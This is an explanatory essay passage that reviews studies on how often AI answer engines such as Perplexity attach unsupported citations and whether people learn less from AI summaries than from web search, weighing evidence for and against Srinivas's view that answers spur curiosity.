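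### How many errors go unseen in 100 answers?

Suppose 100 people each get one answer from Sonar. Seo and colleagues could check an average of 11.4 citations per answer, or 1,140 in total, and at a failure rate of 34.1%, about 389 of those would be unsupported. If people click as rarely as they did on Google's summaries, one person in the 100 opens a source. If that person picks a citation at random and reads the page carefully, the chance of finding an unsupported one is 34.1%, so on average the group finds about 0.3 of the 389.

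| Model | Citations in 100 answers | Unsupported | Found if 1 person in 100 opens a source | Found if everyone opens one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 1,140 | 389 | 0.3 | 34 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 680 | 122 | 0.2 | 18 |

This estimate is rough because it combines Google's click rate with Perplexity's failure rate. It also counts unsupported citations, and Seo and colleagues did not measure how many of the cited claims were false. If one in ten were, Sonar would have attached about 39 citations to false claims, and readers would almost never find out.

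In the table, switching to the reasoning model removes 267 unsupported citations, while persuading every reader to open a source would find only 34. If the aim is fewer errors, Srinivas's bet on better models makes more sense than urging people to click. But the reasoning model was no better at choosing suitable sources, and Seo and colleagues found that in two of the three same-company pairs they compared, the larger model was less faithful to its sources than the smaller one.

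People are more likely to check the footnote when a claim looks wrong, which should help them catch errors. But in an early audit of AI search engines, fluent, useful-looking statements were less likely to be supported than clumsy ones. Nelson Liu, who worked on the audit, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the more convincing a statement looks, the more suspicious people should be of it.

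Liu also said that he almost never checks Wikipedia's sources and trusts it anyway. Srinivas likes the comparison with Wikipedia, and told Fridman that Perplexity's footnotes are the same idea as Wikipedia's rule that every edit needs a source. But a Wikipedia reader who follows a footnote and finds a mistake can fix it for every later reader. Perplexity writes its answer for one person, and if that person doesn't check it, probably nobody will.

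## Do people learn more or less from AI answers than from their own search?

People might learn less from an answer than from the pages behind it, even if every footnote were accurate. Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). In most of the experiments, people learned about a topic from either an LLM or web links and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used the LLM wrote shorter, vaguer advice and felt they had learned less.

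However, in a 2026 trial that gave everyone the same study time, students with access to AI learned more. Whether people learn more or less from AI seems to depend largely on what they do after the first answer, and Srinivas's argument also depends on this.

### Advice on planting a garden

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. One group learned how to plant one through Google and the other through ChatGPT, and both could search or ask questions for as long as they liked. The ChatGPT users spent less time learning and less time writing advice for the friend, and they said they had learned fewer new things.

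Melumad adds in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that the ChatGPT group's advice was less factual and more generic. Readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used found this advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

To test whether ChatGPT users had shallower knowledge only because they saw less varied information, Melumad and Yun had 1,979 people type a single query and then showed everyone the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some people saw ordinary results and others saw its AI summaries. In both experiments, the people who read summaries still had shallower knowledge.

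The experiment closest to how Perplexity works used a version of ChatGPT that gave web links with its answers. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, roughly 800 people took part, and only about one in four clicked on a link. The group still learned less than people using ordinary search. But because about three-quarters of the group never opened a source, its average would barely change even if reading the sources helped a lot, so the result doesn't tell us much about the people who did read them. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Science News Explores that following the links would bring some of the benefits of a web search.

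Advice is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Someone could learn a lot about gardens and then put little effort into the advice, especially since, as Hedrih points out, participants' pay did not depend on its quality. But the LLM users also reported learning less, and the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered to participants.

### Why effort might matter

*Is AI making us stupid?*, a 2026 review by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, connects Melumad and Yun's results to older research on memory. When people can store information elsewhere, such as on a computer, they are less likely to remember it, partly, it seems, because they put less effort into learning it. An AI summary similarly spares them most of the work of a web search.

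Someone who reads two insurers' pages, for example, may find that one counts prescriptions towards the deductible and the other doesn't. To make sense of this, they have to work out what a deductible is for. With an answer engine, they could read a one-sentence explanation of the difference, which they might understand but soon forget.

Not all effort is useful, though. Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning and Engaging With AI* that people learn from some difficulties but that too many sources can overwhelm them. Srinivas worked hard to get through insurers' ads, and that probably taught him very little about insurance. An AI summary removes both the useful effort and the useless effort. Marois and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Stadler and colleagues in which people used either ChatGPT or Google to make a recommendation about nanoparticles in sunscreen,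 a question without a settled answer. The ChatGPT users found the task less demanding but gave weaker arguments for their recommendations.

Cash and colleagues expect offloading to harm particular skills much more than basic abilities such as attention, which hardly change even when people train them. In one study they cite, doctors found adenomas, a type of growth, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% afterwards when the tool was unavailable.

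*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a better-known study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with neither. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* reports that there were only 54 participants and that the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. They were also worse at quoting their own essays minutes later, but people would naturally struggle to quote sentences that ChatGPT wrote. Weaker connectivity during one task is not brain damage, though the study is often read that way. Kosmyna herself objected to headlines about "brain rot".

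### The same 35 minutes

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found nearly the opposite of Melumad and Yun's result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as CRISPR gene editing, and write an essay on it. Everyone could use the web and had a link to a short introductory reading, and a random subset could also use AI.

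The students then took a five-question test without any help. Those with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. That is only about a third of a question per student, but a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead and wrote better essays without AI. About 30% of the students with access didn't use AI, but their results are included in that group's averages. If AI only helped the students who used it, their gain on the first test was about 10 points.

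How long people spent learning probably explains much of the disagreement. Melumad and Yun's ChatGPT users stopped sooner, while Contractor and Reyes's two groups spent the same time on average. In the latter study, students with AI spent slightly less of that time writing and slightly more reading and searching. More than half asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, while 29% had it draft text.

But other things differed too. Contractor and Reyes told students their payment depended on how well they did, which gave them a reason to keep working. The students also had a decent introductory reading, so they could use AI to understand a source instead of replacing it.

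Contractor and Reyes also went through the ChatGPT logs, and classed 61% of the AI users as working with it, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. As critics would predict, students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in better essays but lost that advantage a week later, when they had to write without it. However, if about half the students were in the AI group, that 9% is around seven people. They also chose to use AI that way, so they may have cared less about the topic from the start.

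Marois and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which people could move on whenever they liked. Participants wrote short answers to 12 questions, such as what environmental challenges sea turtles face, using either a web search or a chatbot whose answers they could check online. About half an hour later, they took a surprise memory test. The web group got 50.6% right and the chatbot group 43.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 56 people, the study could easily have missed a real one. Based on the spread of scores, the true average for chatbot users could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 points lower to 3 points higher than for web searchers.

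Ordinary search is not always the active process that critics have in mind. The web group answered about half of the questions purely by copying and pasting, compared with 58% for the chatbot group. In both groups, people who copied more remembered less, and people who visited more websites remembered more. This doesn't prove that visiting websites helps, because careful people may both read more and remember more.

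### Tutors and shortcuts

Randomly assigning people different tools is a better way to test whether it matters how they use AI. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues did this with high school students learning math. Students given a chatbot that would solve the practice problems for them did better at the practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test where nobody had AI. Students given an AI tutor that offered teacher-designed hints instead of solutions did no worse on the test than students without AI. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, although doing no worse is a modest result for a tutor.

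There are signs of the same harm outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared students' work on math problems before and after the release of ChatGPT. Afterwards, students finished word problems faster when unsupervised, and did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. Few of the other changes in students' lives in those years seem likely to have sped them up only when they were unsupervised.

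Results for AI tutors look better, but few help settle the question about search. In *StudentBench* (2026), people learned equally well from AI and human tutors when preparing for the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school. The researchers tested them immediately and had no group that practiced alone, so some of the gain may have come from the practice. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), students were still 15 to 19 percentage points above their starting scores four weeks after learning with one of three AI systems, but every group used AI. Contractor and Reyes also mention a college physics trial by Kestin and colleagues, who compared AI with active learning in class. Comparisons like these could help a university decide whether to buy an AI tutor, but they don't show whether someone who is curious about physics should use Google or Perplexity.

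Reviews that pool many trials are also fairly positive. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* found that LLM learning aids raised knowledge by about half a standard deviation on average across 12 studies. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from serious harm to a very large benefit. *The calculator analogy* covers four other reviews from 2025, all generally favorable. One of them found smaller and more fragile benefits for students' autonomy than for their knowledge, which should worry Srinivas a bit, since he cares about people choosing their own questions.

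### Where the saved thinking goes

Srinivas thinks AI frees people to explore, so he could reply that saving effort is the point. The blogger Andy Masley argues more generally that many worries about chatbots rest on a "lump of cognition" fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of thinking to do, so that people must think less whenever a machine does some of it. The name adapts the "lump of labor" fallacy in economics, the same mistake about jobs. Masley says people can put the thinking they save on one task into another.

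Suppose someone learns 70% as much about vegetable gardens from ChatGPT as they would from Google, but in half the time. They could spend the time saved learning about compost and end up knowing more overall. Melumad and Yun measured what people learned about one topic, so they would have missed this.

A commenter on Masley's post used his comparison with labor to argue against him. Machines did not reduce the amount of physical work to be done in the world, but people in rich countries now get so little exercise from their jobs that they need sport to stay healthy. The commenter thinks homework and writing keep the mind healthy in the way sport does the body.

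Newport makes a similar point in *Is AI Making Us Lazy?*, a reply to a tech executive who had argued that the spreadsheet didn't kill math. He thinks the feeling of strain is often a by-product of getting smarter, and compares avoiding it to riding an electric scooter on the marches at a military boot camp. The recruits would arrive sooner, but arriving isn't the purpose of the marches. He is happy for people to use AI for work emails and reports, where the purpose is to communicate.

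Masley also accepts that some kinds of thinking are bad to hand over, so he and Newport mostly disagree about which ones. Health insurance is a hard case because Srinivas mainly needed coverage for his employee, much as an office worker needs to get an email sent, but he had to understand deductibles well enough to choose a plan.

Bastani's experiment supports Newport, because the students who skipped the effort of practice did worse at what they were practicing. Masley needs evidence that people put the effort they save to good use, and Contractor and Reyes provide a little. Their students shifted about 5% of their study time away from writing, mostly to reading and searching. But the students couldn't leave early if they finished early, so they had little reason to rush, and at home they might have spent the saved time watching television.

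### Do people ask a second question?

Srinivas says that an answer starts a chain of questions, but most of these experiments didn't test that. When Melumad and Yun showed people one fixed set of results, they tested a single answer. Srinivas could accept that one answer teaches people less than several web pages do, and still argue that the participants should have been able to ask follow-up questions. Bastani's students were practicing math and Kosmyna's participants were writing essays, so neither study has much to do with following your curiosity.

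The garden experiment is more of a problem for Srinivas. People could ask ChatGPT as many follow-up questions as they liked, yet they stopped sooner than the people using Google. Marois and colleagues' chatbot users sent an average of only 1.4 prompts per question, although they had up to ten minutes for each. The researchers picked the topics in both studies, and people may well ask more about topics they choose themselves. But his own examples include health insurance, which he looked into only because an employee needed it.

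Contractor and Reyes's students came closest to what Srinivas describes. Many of them asked ChatGPT to explain things, and the group as a whole read more and learned more. They also rated their enjoyment 11% higher than the other students did, which might make them more likely to return to the subject. But the second session tested what they remembered, not whether they had looked anything up since the first.

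*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings from outside the laboratory that link LLM use with more exploration. However, as with Comet's early users, people who like to explore may be quicker to take up LLMs. Researchers could test whether the answers make people more curious by randomly giving them either an answer engine or an ordinary search engine for a few months, then counting how often each group looks into something nobody asked them to.
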